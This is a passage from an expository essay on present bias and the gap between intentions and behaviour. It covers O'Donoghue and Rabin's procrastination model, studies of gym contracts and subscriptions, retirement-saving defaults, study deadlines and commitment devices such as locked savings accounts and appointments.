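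A sophisticated Ruth has the same β but knows that she may want to wait tomorrow as well. A two-day delay would count for 0.7 × 15 = 10.50, which is worse than cancelling now. She will accept a delay of one day but not two, so she cancels today unless she is confident that she will cancel tomorrow.

Ruth doesn't have to be completely naïve to get stuck. Write c for the effort and s for the daily charge. Waiting a day looks better to her if β(c + s) is less than c, and she expects to act tomorrow if β̂(c + s) is at least c. She therefore puts the task off forever whenever

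β < c/(c + s) ≤ β̂.

For the chess course, c/(c + s) is 10/12.50 = 0.8. With a true β of 0.7, she never cancels if she believes her β will be at least 0.8. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved more generally that in any given situation a person must have some minimum degree of naïveté to procrastinate badly, but that any degree, however small, is enough in some situation. The milder biases that economists have measured can also keep someone from ever cancelling when the daily charge is small. Someone with a β of 0.87 would cancel the $2.50 course at once. At 50 cents a day, the ratio would be 0.95, and she would keep the course forever if she believed her β was at least that high.

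In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, gaining a better option can leave a person worse off. The person chooses which task to plan by its long-run benefit, but decides whether to do it today by comparing the effort with the cost of a short delay. Suppose cancelling took Ruth only $5 of effort. She would do it today, because waiting a day would count for 0.7 × (5 + 2.50) = $5.25. Then she learns that she could be $4 a day better off by switching to a better course, although comparing the courses would take $20 of effort. In the model, she can do only one of the two tasks. She plans the switch because it is worth more in the long run, but waiting a day counts for only 0.7 × (20 + 4) = $16.80, less than the $20 of effort today, so she does neither. For the same reason, people can procrastinate more over important goals than over trivial ones, because important goals encourage more ambitious plans.

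### Members of three health clubs

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier looked for such mistakes in the billing and attendance records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs, covering about three years from April 1997. At the two larger clubs, the standard monthly contract cost between $70 and $85 and continued until the member cancelled in person or in writing. The annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and lapsed after a year unless the member renewed it. People could also pay $12 a visit or $100 for a ten-visit pass.

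Many members paid a reduced fee, often because an employer subsidised it. DellaVigna and Malmendier therefore compared costs for the 866 people on monthly contracts who paid more than $70 a month themselves. In their first six months, these members came about 4.3 times a month and paid more than $17 a visit, when the pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Four in five would have saved money by buying passes for the same number of visits. Over a whole membership, they lost an average of about $600 out of roughly $1,400 spent. People who started on annual contracts broke even, largely because those contracts expired automatically.

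Monthly members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between their last visit and the end of their contract, costing them $187, and for a fifth of them the gap was at least four months. Monthly members paid extra for the right to cancel at any time, yet after 14 months they were 17% more likely than annual members to still be enrolled.

Members who chose annual contracts came about 10% more often in the second to fourth months than those who chose monthly ones, so members did know something about themselves. But nobody had asked them how often they expected to come. DellaVigna and Malmendier instead surveyed 48 gym users in a Californian shopping mall, who expected to make an average of 9.5 visits in the following month. The average at the three clubs was 4.17. A $70 contract would have been a bargain at 9.5 visits a month. The comparison is only suggestive, because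 the two groups were different people in different states.

### Other explanations for the overpayment

A member might overpay on purpose. In his MIT lectures, *Psychology and Economics*, Schilbach (2020) explains that a sophisticated person, who foresees that she won't feel like exercising, could buy a contract that makes each further visit free. She regards the extra expense as the price of getting herself to go.

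This could account for the $17 visits, but it is hard to reconcile with the late cancellations, because someone who foresees her own delays has good reason to cut them short. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated how long a member who seldom attends would take to cancel if the effort cost her about $15. A sophisticated member would take less than 15 days on average, even with a β as low as 0.5. A naïve one with a β of 0.7 would take about 60 days on average and would have a one-in-five chance of taking more than four months, which is close to the members' actual behaviour.

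The match is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation spreads the fee evenly over the month. In fact, a member owed another month's fee only if she failed to cancel before the 10th. On the last day before the deadline, a naïve member with a β of 0.7 would weigh $15 of effort against a discounted fee of 0.7 × $70 = $49, and would cancel. To miss several deadlines in a row, she would also have to lose track of the date or the contract, so some inattention seems necessary to explain the longest delays.

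Inattention cannot explain everything either. People who know they are forgetful should be wary of a contract that renews automatically, yet nearly nine in ten members started with one. Forgetting to cancel also doesn't explain why members overpaid for visits in the first six months, or the forecasts in the mall. Members may have made two separate mistakes, one about exercising and one about paperwork. DellaVigna and Malmendier prefer a single cause, and point out that the members who paid most per visit also tended to take longest to cancel. The correlation was only about 0.19, though, so there could easily be more than one cause.

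Some people dislike paying each time they go. The ten-visit pass largely avoids this, since the member pays in advance and then shows a card at the desk. DellaVigna and Malmendier also asked the people in the mall to imagine that they expected to go five times a month. Thirty of the 48 chose passes over a $70 monthly contract, while the other 18 chose the contract, although it cost $20 a month more than the visits would have. A substantial minority may therefore value a flat fee for its own sake or for the motivation it provides, but most people in the survey did not value it enough to pay the difference.

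Sales staff had an incentive to push monthly contracts, and new members may not have known about the alternatives. Members of one health insurance plan almost certainly did know, because the insurer listed both of their options together, a discount on a flat-fee contract or visits at $6 each. The 1,566 who took the monthly contract still paid an average of $10.31 a visit.

Optimism about free time is harder to rule out. Someone who expects next month to be quieter than this one will overestimate both how often she will exercise and how soon she will deal with the paperwork, even if she has no present bias. DellaVigna and Malmendier concede that she would behave like someone who is naïve about her present bias, so their records can't be used to distinguish the two.

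### Asking people for forecasts

Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, compared people's forecasts of their own gym attendance with how often they actually went. They recruited Berkeley students and staff who did not go to a gym regularly, and 111 provided complete data. At two meetings a month apart, participants predicted how often they would visit the campus gym in particular weeks later in the term. Between the meetings, about half of them could earn $100 by going twice a week.

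At the first meeting, people predicted between 2.5 and 5.5 times as many visits as they later made, and at the second they still predicted between two and four times as many. They may have exaggerated to impress the researchers, so Acland and Levy also inferred their forecasts from choices about money. They offered coupons that would pay between $1 and $7 for each day of attendance in a given week, and asked people to choose between a coupon and various fixed sums. If someone values a $2 coupon at $6, she presumably expects to go about three times. These valuations implied slightly fewer visits than people had predicted directly, but still far more than they made.

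The coupons also bear on the idea that people pay to motivate themselves. A sophisticated person who wanted motivation should have valued a coupon at more than the cash she expected to collect from it, since it would also get her to the gym. On average, people valued the coupons at less than the cash they expected to collect. In an earlier version of the paper, Acland and Levy estimated that people failed to foresee about two-thirds of their own present bias. Someone with a β of 0.7, for example, would believe it to be 0.9, and with those values Ruth would never cancel her $2.50 course.

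Some of the error seemed to come from misjudging free time. Between the two meetings, people lowered their predictions by about three-quarters of a visit a week, even when Acland and Levy compared forecasts made equally far ahead. Acland and Levy suggest that students begin a term expecting more free time than they will have. A few weeks of term should have corrected much of that, but the later forecasts were still at least double the actual number of visits.

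Acland and Levy also reported that the $100 offer created a gym habit that people had failed to predict. März (2019), in *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”*, showed that this result rested on misreported estimates and that the correct ones do not confirm a habit. His correction concerns the effect of the offer and does not change the finding that people generally overestimate their attendance.

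For *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?* (2017), Carrera, Royer and colleagues invited all 836 people who joined a gym in a Midwestern city over eight months to take part in a trial, and 690 did. On joining, participants said they would come about three times a week. Those in the control group, who had no financial incentive to attend, came twice in the first week and about once a week by the end of the second month.

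Carrera and colleagues also asked the new members how likely they were to come at least nine times in the first six weeks. This asks for a forecast more directly than the figure of three visits a week, which could express a hope. The average answer was about 78%, but 48% of the control group came that often. Across the whole trial, 95% of participants expected to come more than once a week, but 63% did so in the first month and 34% in the third. Inexperience doesn't seem to be the main reason, since about 45% of participants said they had already tried and failed to keep up an exercise routine.

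Carrera and colleagues offered three other groups a reward for making nine visits in those six weeks: a $30 gift card, a $60 gift card or an item worth about $30. The share reaching nine visits rose by about 9 percentage points. But the average number of visits rose by less than one over the six weeks, which was not statistically significant, and the rewards had no detectable effect afterwards. Doubling the gift card to $60 made little difference to average attendance.

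Overconfidence may have weakened the rewards. People who knew they could earn a reward rated their chances of reaching nine visits hardly higher than the control group rated its own. If a new member already feels sure of coming nine times, the reward gives her little reason to go on any given day. The sums may also have been too small. In the journal version of the paper, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) note that all five earlier trials that paid $10 or more a visit produced large increases while the payments lasted. Their own rewards were $3.33 or $6.67 a visit. Even in the five earlier trials, lasting effects were usually modest or absent.

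### Subscriptions that people fail to cancel

Going to the gym takes effort every time, but a subscription continues if the customer does nothing. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) found a way to see how many subscribers would leave if subscriptions ended by default. They used American payment card records from 2017 to 2021 for ten large services, including entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers. When a card expires or goes missing, the subscription usually stops unless the customer gives the service her new details.

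The services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month and about 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement. Subscriptions moved to other cards are unlikely to explain much of the difference, because spending on the replaced cards soon returned almost to its old level.

Einav and colleagues then estimated how much this inertia adds to sellers' revenue. If it comes from inattention, subscribers to the average service consider whether to renew in only 18% of months. This raises revenue by an average of 87% compared with fully attentive subscribers, with a range from 14% to 230% across services. At the service with the highest figure, the average subscription lasts 14.2 months instead of 3.9. If inertia comes from the trouble of cancelling, the average increase in revenue is about 120%. Both calculations assume that the same people would sign up with or without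 inertia. In the inattention model, requiring an active decision every six months would remove about 45% of the extra revenue.

In *Discussion*, a set of slides on the paper, Strulov-Shlain concludes that much of this revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers. He adds that the remedy depends on whether they don't notice the charge or find it too much trouble to cancel. But not everyone who left when a card expired had been paying for something unwanted, since a subscriber who mildly wants to keep a service may let it lapse to avoid typing in a card number. Einav and colleagues think that inattention is probably the stronger force, and cite a 2021 industry survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. The average respondent spent more than three times her first guess.

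Inertia is a forecasting mistake only if people don't expect it. Einav and colleagues describe a field experiment, reported by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain in 2023, in which a European newspaper offered some readers a subscription that renewed automatically and others one that ended by itself. Fewer people signed up when renewal was automatic, so at least some readers foresaw they might not get round to cancelling. As in the gym studies, people seem to know they have a weakness, but the gym forecasts suggest they underestimate it.

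### Choosing for a future self who does not turn up

If present bias were Ruth's only problem, decisions she made in advance would be fairly trustworthy, because β reduces the weight of future efforts and future benefits alike. This would suggest that she should choose her courses and contracts well before any temptation arrives.

The value of a gym contract depends on how often the buyer will go. Suppose a gym charges $75 a month or $10 a visit, so that the monthly contract pays for itself at 7.5 visits. Someone who expects to go 9.5 times a month, like the people in the mall, calculates that the contract will save her $20 a month. If she then goes 4.3 times, like the members in New England, she pays $32 a month more than she would have paid by the visit. Her arithmetic was correct and nothing was tempting her when she signed, but she overestimated how often she would go.

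Revealed preference is an unreliable guide to how much a gym member values exercise when she goes less often than she expected. DellaVigna and Malmendier point out that anyone who saw only the contracts, and assumed that members forecast correctly, would conclude that they exercised at least twice a week. Her attendance suggests that she cares much less about exercise than her contract implies. But she chose the contract on a false forecast, and she skipped visits because of present bias or because the month was busier than she had expected.

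She was wrong about what she would do, but she may still be right that she would be better off exercising twice a week. So a choice made in advance can be good evidence of what someone aspires to but poor evidence of which service will help her. If she is going to come once a week, she should buy the pass, even if she sincerely intends to come more often.

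## Savings and study plans that are not carried out

A gym contract reveals a member's expectations only indirectly. Psychologists usually measure the intention–behaviour gap by asking people what they intend to do, then checking later whether they have done it. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, define an intention as a self-instruction or a decision to act. They distinguish intending to reach a goal, such as getting fit, from intending to do something specific, such as exercising five times a week. Ruth's ten-minute rule is an intention of the second kind, so it is easier to check than her intention to become good at chess.

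### How far intentions predict behaviour

Researchers usually ask people to rate how strongly they intend to do something, record what they do over the following weeks or months, and calculate the correlation. Conner and Norman combined six earlier reviews covering 465 studies and found an average correlation of 0.42, so differences in intention account for about 18% of the differences in behaviour. Some of this correlation reflects habit, since people who already run tend to say they intend to run. In the 239 studies that took past behaviour into account, the correlation fell to 0.22.

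A correlation between intentions and behavior can miss the gap altogether. If everyone in a group exercised exactly two days a week less than planned, the correlation would be perfect even though nobody kept to their plan. To count failures, researchers can sort people by whether they intended to act and whether they did. Sheeran and Webb (2016) report in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* that the gap comes mainly from "inclined abstainers", who meant to act and didn't. Few people act without having meant to. In an earlier review of studies on exercise, cancer screening and condom use, Sheeran found that about half of those who intended to act did.

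None of this shows that intentions cause behaviour, since someone with free evenings may be more likely both to plan to study and to do it. To test for causation, Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 of a standard deviation and behaviour by 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person had stronger intentions than about 75% of the control group, but did more than about 64% of it.

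Stronger intentions probably don't explain all of that. Conner and Norman note that Webb and Sheeran found 15 more experiments in which the treatment hardly changed intentions, yet behaviour still rose by 0.20. Some treatments evidently work in other ways, for example by making people more confident that they can perform the behaviour.

Two later reviews are narrower, and Conner and Norman still consider the 2006 review the most comprehensive. Ryan Rhodes and Lira Dickau found 11 experiments on exercise, in which intentions rose by 0.45 standard deviations and behaviour by only 0.15. A 2016 review of 25 experiments on exercise and diet, led by Máirtín McDermott, found increases of 0.64 and 0.41. In all three reviews, behaviour changed between a third and two-thirds as much as intentions did. These fractions don't measure the share of plans that people carried out, because a standard deviation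 on a questionnaire and a standard deviation of weekly exercise are not comparable amounts.

### Plans to save more, checked against company records

Retirement saving is a good place to look for the gap between what people aspire to and what they do, because employers keep exact records of it. Many American employees have a 401(k), an account that receives a percentage of their salary. They choose the percentage, and the employer often adds a matching contribution. For *Defined Contribution Pensions* (2002), Choi, Laibson and colleagues surveyed employees of a large food company in January 2001 and compared the 195 usable replies with the company's 401(k) records.

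On average, the respondents thought they should be saving 13.9% of their income. Out of every 100, 68 said they were saving too little, and 24 of those 68 planned to raise their contributions in the next few months. Just over half of those planning an increase said they would make it within a month, and another quarter said within two. After four months, only 3 of the 24 had raised their contributions.

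The numbers are small. About 46 of the 195 respondents both thought they saved too little and planned to save more, and six or seven of them did. Choi and colleagues also admit that it isn't clear what people meant when they said they intended to save more. People sometimes say they intend to do something out of politeness, when they mean only that they know they should.

They describe a similar shortfall at an insurance company that ran one-hour seminars on personal finance in 2000. Nearly all the attendees who weren't yet in the company's 401(k) plan said afterwards that they would join it, but by the end of June only 14% had. Among existing members who attended, 28% planned to raise their contributions and 8% did. Those who acted seem to have done so almost at once, because people who had attended months earlier were hardly more likely to have made a change than recent attendees.

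Over the same six months, 7% of non-members who hadn't attended a seminar joined the plan, and 5% of members who hadn't attended raised their contributions. So probably no more than half of the attendees who joined did so because of the seminar.

### Enrolling people automatically

When people mean to save but don't get round to it, an employer can enrol them automatically unless they object. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) found that automatic enrolment greatly increased participation in a 401(k). Many of the new members also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, although few earlier employees had chosen either. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the defaults as advice.

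Choi and colleagues compared employees hired before and after three large companies introduced automatic enrolment in their savings plans. After six months, between 26% and 43% of those who had to sign up for themselves had joined, compared with between 86% and 96% under automatic enrolment. The gap then narrowed as more people signed up. After three years, 65% to 69% of those who had to sign up and were still at the companies had joined, about 30 percentage points fewer than under automatic enrolment. Most people who had to sign up eventually did, but many took more than a year, although joining could have earned them an employer's contribution from the start.

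A high participation rate doesn't prove that everyone enrolled wants to save, since inertia would also keep in people who would rather have the cash. But people do seem to get round to opting out when the default is far enough from what they want. In *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied a plan that took 12% of income unless employees chose otherwise. A year after being hired, only a quarter had kept the default, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults.

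Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a programme called Save More Tomorrow for people who want to save more but not yet. Employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their retirement account, so their take-home pay never falls. The increases continue until the employee reaches a preset limit or opts out. An increase that starts next year appeals to a present-biased employee, just as Tuesday's practice appeals to Ruth on Monday. Unlike Ruth, who still has to act when Tuesday comes, the employee doesn't have to do anything more unless she wants to stop.

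Benartzi and Thaler (2013), in *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis*, report that 78% of the employees who received the offer at the first company joined, and that their saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in just under four years. The increase is large, but these employees chose to join, and there was no randomly selected control group to show how much they would have saved otherwise.

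### The long-run effect on savings

Employers later began to raise contributions automatically for everyone who didn't opt out. Benartzi, Thaler and Ehud Peleg found in an early study that this lifted acceptance from about 25% to about 85%. For most of the companies, though, they could only count people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues checked whether contributions went up when each increase was due. In 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance was higher, at 60% to 63%, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard.

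The main part of the 2024 study covers nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases or both between 2005 and 2011. Choi and colleagues compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. They calculated what each person would have accumulated at a constant investment return, including the employer contributions she was entitled to keep and subtracting withdrawals. They then converted the result into a steady saving rate.

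An estimate based on first-year contributions, which assumed that 85% of people accepted automatic increases, was that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income. The full calculation gave 0.6%, which is $300 a year instead of $1,300 for someone earning $50,000. Automatic enrolment on its own added 0.6%, and automatic increases added 0.2% at companies that already enrolled people automatically.

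Some of the early gain from automatic enrolment disappears because employees who have to join for themselves catch up. They raise their contributions faster than those whom the company enrols, and they make most of the later increases without an automatic policy. This makes the food-company survey less discouraging, because four months was long enough to show that people had missed their own timetable, but not that they would never save more.

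Much of the rest is lost when people change jobs, which many do within a few years. Some leave before they have earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and on average leavers cash out 42% of the money in their accounts. Choi and colleagues cite a model by Beshears and others in which present bias leads people to keep the default, because changing it takes effort now, and later to spend the money once a job change lets them withdraw it. But some leavers may need the cash, especially if they have lost their job.

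The estimate of 0.6% is uncertain because it comes from only nine companies and assumes that people who leave behave the same way in every later job, under the same kind of plan. When Choi and colleagues instead assumed that acceptance of automatic increases matched Vanguard's level and, optimistically, that none of the additional increases would have happened anyway, the estimated effect of adding automatic increases rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of income. Automatic policies seem to help people save, but by much less than their first-year results suggested.

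### Essays, theses and online courses

In a 1994 experiment, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took about 56. Fewer than a third finished by the day they had predicted. When the researchers asked how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as possible, the students' average answer was 49 days, still about a week less than the average time taken.

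A thesis can run late because the student underestimates the work or because she keeps putting it off. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch looked for signs that students expected to put work off. Professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had to write three short papers in a term. In one class, the lecturer spaced the deadlines evenly. In the other, students set their own binding deadlines and lost marks for each day they were late. They gained nothing by handing a paper in early, so a student who trusted herself should have chosen the last day of term for all three. Dean reports that 73% committed themselves to at least one earlier deadline.

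The class with evenly spaced deadlines got better marks. Ariely and Wertenbroch hadn't assigned people to the two classes at random, so they ran a second experiment with random assignment. Sixty students had three weeks to proofread three texts. They earned money for each error they found and lost some for lateness. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those with a single deadline at the end found the fewest, and those who set their own came in between. So people seemed to know that they needed deadlines, but didn't set the most useful ones.

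Later evidence is less encouraging. Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman gave students dull tasks to complete by a fixed date and let some of them set earlier deadlines for themselves. According to Dean, between 31% and 62% did so. Yet the deadlines did not make students more likely to finish, and students can fail to keep them just as they can fail to keep other plans.

Some of the widest gaps between intention and action are in free online courses. In 2014, Justin Reich compared the intentions students stated at the start of nine Harvard courses with what they went on to do. Of those who said they intended to complete the course, 22% earned a certificate, compared with 6% of those who meant only to browse.

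Several small trials had suggested that students who write down when and where they will study are more likely to finish. René Kizilcec, Justin Reich and colleagues tested planning prompts and other brief exercises with about 250,000 students on 247 online courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. They reported in 2020 that the planning prompts made students more active for the first few weeks but did not increase the number who completed their courses. In a study of more than 9,000 students at three colleges, Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues helped students draw up a weekly study timetable and sent them follow-up text messages. They found no improvement in grades or in the number of courses passed.

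A good plan can still leave a wide gap between what people intend and what they do. Sheeran and Webb cite research by Ying Zhang and Ayelet Fishbach, who found that people with optimistic goals put in more effort than people with realistic ones, and performed better as a result. If Ruth plans an hour of practice and does thirty minutes, she falls further short of her plan than if she had planned twenty minutes and done them all, but she practises for ten minutes more.

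### Finding the cause of a gap

People may say they have a plan because they think the questioner wants to hear it. This is a particular worry for the financial seminars, where attendees filled in the form just as the seminar ended. Researchers can check by comparing people's other answers with records. At the food company, those who said they saved too little contributed 5.8% of their income on average, while those who said they saved about the right amount contributed 9.0%, so people were at least truthful about their current saving. In Acland and Levy's gym study, people still greatly overestimated their visits when money was at stake, so a wish to please the questioner can't explain most of the overestimate.

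Others have a plan and then change it, sometimes for good reasons. American share prices fell sharply in early 2001, and a few of the food company's employees may have decided that it was a bad time to put more into a retirement fund. Researchers can find out how often plans change by asking people about the same intention twice. Conner and Norman report a study in which intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose answers were stable, but at only 0.27 among people whose answers had shifted. So much of the apparent gap comes from people who no longer have the intention they first reported. But researchers can't tell from a second answer whether someone changed their mind because of good advice or a tiring day.

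People also fail to carry out plans because they forget them. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, after a five-second delay, 8% of healthy young adults forgot to do something they had intended to do, and 24% forgot when the researchers divided their attention. If forgetting were the main reason that plans fail, reminders should close most of the gap, but the text messages that Oreopoulos and colleagues sent to students did not. This suggests that the students remembered their timetables well enough and ignored them.

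*Serenity Now, Save Later?* (2021), by Bhargava and Conell-Price, is the best attempt to separate the causes of low retirement saving. They recruited 1,137 employees of a large American company who were saving little, although the employer matched every dollar they contributed up to 4% of salary. The employees answered questions about their finances, learned that they were not on track for a secure retirement, and received simple instructions for raising their contributions. The researchers also randomly assigned some of them to one of three treatments: a personal recommendation about how much to save, a clear explanation of the employer's match, or a $10 gift card for visiting the enrolment website and thinking about their decision.

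The recommendation gave people a more accurate idea of how much they needed to save but had no effect on what they saved. Many had already known that they were saving too little. Explaining the match made no difference either, even among people who had underestimated it. The thesis writers had underestimated how long their work would take, but people did not seem to overestimate how long enrolling would take. Few thought it would take long enough to put them off, and telling them how quick it was did not raise saving.

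The $10 gift card led between 8% and 16% of employees to increase their contributions, and the increases lasted for at least the four months that Bhargava and Conell-Price could observe. Among people who had not been claiming the full match, those who responded to the card stood to gain an average of about $2,600 from the employer in the following year. It is hard to explain why someone would act for $10 now but not for $2,600 later unless she gives special weight to the present. Employees whose survey answers suggested present bias were also two to three and a half times as responsive to the card as the others.

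The card may also have worked partly by correcting a mistaken belief. Bhargava and Conell-Price found that between 20% and 37% of the employees who weren't in the plan believed they were. These employees had no reason to act on an intention to join, because they thought they already had. To earn the card, they had to visit the website, where they could see that they weren't enrolled. Mistaken employees who were offered the card were three times as likely to raise their contributions as those who weren't offered it.

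The beta–delta model also predicts the wrong kind of delay. The naïve procrastinator described in the previous section always expects to act tomorrow, but most of these employees planned to start saving more only after several weeks or months. A sophisticated procrastinator would delay for no more than a few days, unless enrolling were far more unpleasant than it appears. Bhargava and Conell-Price suggest that people put off financial decisions because thinking about money makes them anxious, and that they expect to be calmer in a few months. This fits the employees' answers, since most reported a good deal of anxiety about their finances and expected it to ease in a few months but not in the next few weeks. So far the evidence is only a correlation between anxiety and delay, and people who save little have other reasons to be anxious.

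## Whether people want to be held to their plans

Someone who knows that she breaks her plans can make them harder to break. Suppose Ruth could set her assistant to withhold the solution to a puzzle for ten minutes, and couldn't change the setting back until the next day. If she turned it on, she would be acting on a second-order desire, because she wants her wish to study to determine what she does at nine o'clock. Researchers usually learn about such desires only from what people say, but Ruth's choice would give even an observer who trusted only behaviour good evidence that she wants more than quick answers. If people rarely make such choices, that observer will find it hard to see their long-run aims.

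In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) define a commitment device as an arrangement that someone enters to help her carry out a plan when she herself is the main threat to it. Commitments range from *soft* to *hard*. A soft commitment carries only a psychological penalty for failure, and their example is a separate savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". A hard commitment carries a real penalty, such as a fine, and the hardest ones remove the tempting option altogether.

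Bryan and colleagues also point out that nobody can recognise a commitment device from the choice alone, because it depends on the person's motive. A woman who buys a season ticket to the opera may be forcing herself to become more cultured or stopping her husband from going to a football match. Researchers try to address this problem by offering restrictions that bring no other benefit. Someone who trusted herself completely would gain nothing by accepting one and would lose the freedom to change her mind.

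A refusal is harder to interpret. Ruth might leave the setting off because she doesn't care much about chess, because she expects to resist the quick answer without help, or because she wants to be free to take it on evenings when she is ill.

### Locked accounts and instalment plans

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a trial with clients of a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank offered some of them an account from which they couldn't withdraw money until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, yet 202 of the 710 people who received the offer (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group. This equaled 81% of what clients had held before the trial, although it leaves out any money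 they kept elsewhere.

Before the offer, Ashraf and colleagues asked everyone to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and between the same sums in six and seven months. Women who chose the smaller sum only when they could have it immediately were more likely to open the account, as the theory of present bias predicts. Among men the link was not statistically significant.

The account stopped people from taking money out but didn't make them put any in. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports that half of the clients made no deposit after the first. Of the 62 who had chosen a target balance, six reached it within a year.

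John therefore tested a contract that required regular deposits, with 913 people in low-income areas of the same region. Everyone received a free ordinary account and help in drawing up a savings plan. Half could make the plan binding by naming a penalty, payable to charity, for falling behind. Another quarter could open a locked account like the earlier one. Of those offered each option, 27% took the instalment contract and 42% the locked account. By the date people had planned to reach their goals, 130 days later on average, the offer of the instalment contract had raised average savings by 429 pesos and the offer of the locked account by 148 pesos, after accounting for penalties.

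But 55% of the people who signed the instalment contract broke it, losing between 150 and 300 pesos, or roughly a day's wage. Most people either stopped right after opening the account or completed the whole plan. This suggests that illness and lost income weren't the main reason, since they should have made people fall behind at all stages of their plans. John suspects that many had chosen penalties too small to work.

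Ruth could easily make this mistake. Her practice session takes 6 units of effort and brings 8 of benefit. With a β of 0.7, it is worth −0.4 to her on the evening itself, so an immediate penalty will get her to practise only if it is larger than 0.4. Suppose she believes her β is 0.73. She then expects a shortfall of only 0.16 and agrees to a penalty of 0.2. On the evening she still skips the session, and she incurs the penalty as well. If she believed her β was above 0.75, she would see no need for a penalty.

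John found some support for this explanation. People whose survey answers suggested that they understood their own present bias were less likely to sign up, so signing up was not a reliable sign of self-knowledge. Those among them who did sign up chose larger penalties and broke the contract less often.

### Appointments instead of fines

In *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*, Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2024) compared a hard commitment with a soft one among 1,232 men recruited in bars in Zomba, Malawi. Of these men, 94% said they were willing to have an HIV test in the future, but 73% had not had one in the previous three months. Tests were free, and clinics seldom had queues.

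For the hard commitment, a man could stake half of his participation payment, about $1.38, and get it back when he visited a clinic. Of all the men, 51% wanted to do this. Of those who then signed up, 41% visited a clinic and the other 59% lost their stake. The offer raised the testing rate by 8 percentage points, from 11% in the control group. Some men collected their stake and left without a test.

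Other men could book a clinic appointment for a day and time they chose. They received a reminder call two days before and paid nothing if they missed it. This offer raised testing by 16 points. Offering both the appointment and the stake raised it by 18 points, not significantly more than offering the appointment alone.

Among men who had asked to stake money but were not given the chance, offering an appointment raised testing by nearly 20 percentage points, more than twice its effect on men who had not asked. Asking seems to have been a sign that a man wanted to be tested and knew he needed help, even though staking money did not work for most of those who got to do it.

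The appointment included a reminder, a fixed time and the sense that somebody was expecting them. The reminder is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because two-thirds of those who received one and had a test came on the day of their appointment. Booking a visit to a free clinic is much simpler than changing a daily habit, so Ruth shouldn't expect an entry in her diary to work as well.

### Why flexibility is often worth more

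In these trials, between a quarter and a half of people accepted a restriction. Outside trials, hardly any firms sell commitment products. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, says that behavioural economists or their students have been involved in most of those that exist. He thinks there are so few because even people who understand their present bias often have little to gain from a commitment.

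His main example is a task that takes an hour, such as joining a savings plan. A person loses $5 for every day she puts it off. Doing the task takes effort that is as bad for her as losing $20 on average, but this figure varies from $0 to $40 depending on how busy she is, and she learns each day's figure only when the day comes. Her β is 0.7 and she knows it. If she binds herself to a deadline, the best one is tomorrow, and she then expects the effort to be as bad as losing $20.

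Without a deadline, the model implies that she will act on the first day when the effort costs less than about $14.70. On average she waits 1.7 days, at a cost of $8.60, and spends $7.30 on effort, for a total of about $16. Without present bias she would act whenever the effort cost less than $20, and her expected total would be $15. Present bias therefore costs her about $1, which is less than the $4 cost of the deadline that would eliminate it.

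A binding deadline is worthwhile for her if each day of delay costs between about $11 and $37. If delay costs more than that, she would act at once anyway. If she mistakenly believes that her β is 0.85, the range narrows to $15–$27. When the effort varies this much, the deadline is worth at most about $2 to her, so she would turn down a contract that cost $5 in fees and trouble. Laibson concludes that uncertainty, naïveté and even a small price can each remove the demand for commitment, but that people may still use commitment devices that are free or nearly free.

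The model describes a single task, but Ruth has to practise every evening. A later paper, *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019), covers activities like hers more directly. It considers a gym visit where the effort required is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. If the effort outweighs the benefit at least one time in five, nobody who believes that her β is 0.8 or more should want a penalty of any size for staying away. Most people in the gym studies believed something close to that about themselves, so the trials found more demand for commitment than this result predicts.

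### Contracts to go to the gym less

Carrera and colleagues recruited 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Each member chose between a certain $80 and $80 paid only if they visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option could never pay more, but 49% chose it. When the target was eight visits, 64% chose the conditional payment, and when it was 16, 32% did.

The members also chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% chose the conditional payment. Nearly half of those who chose a contract to go more also chose the contract to go less with the same threshold. Someone might have a reason to exercise less, but one of those two contracts works against her goal whether she wants to go more or less.

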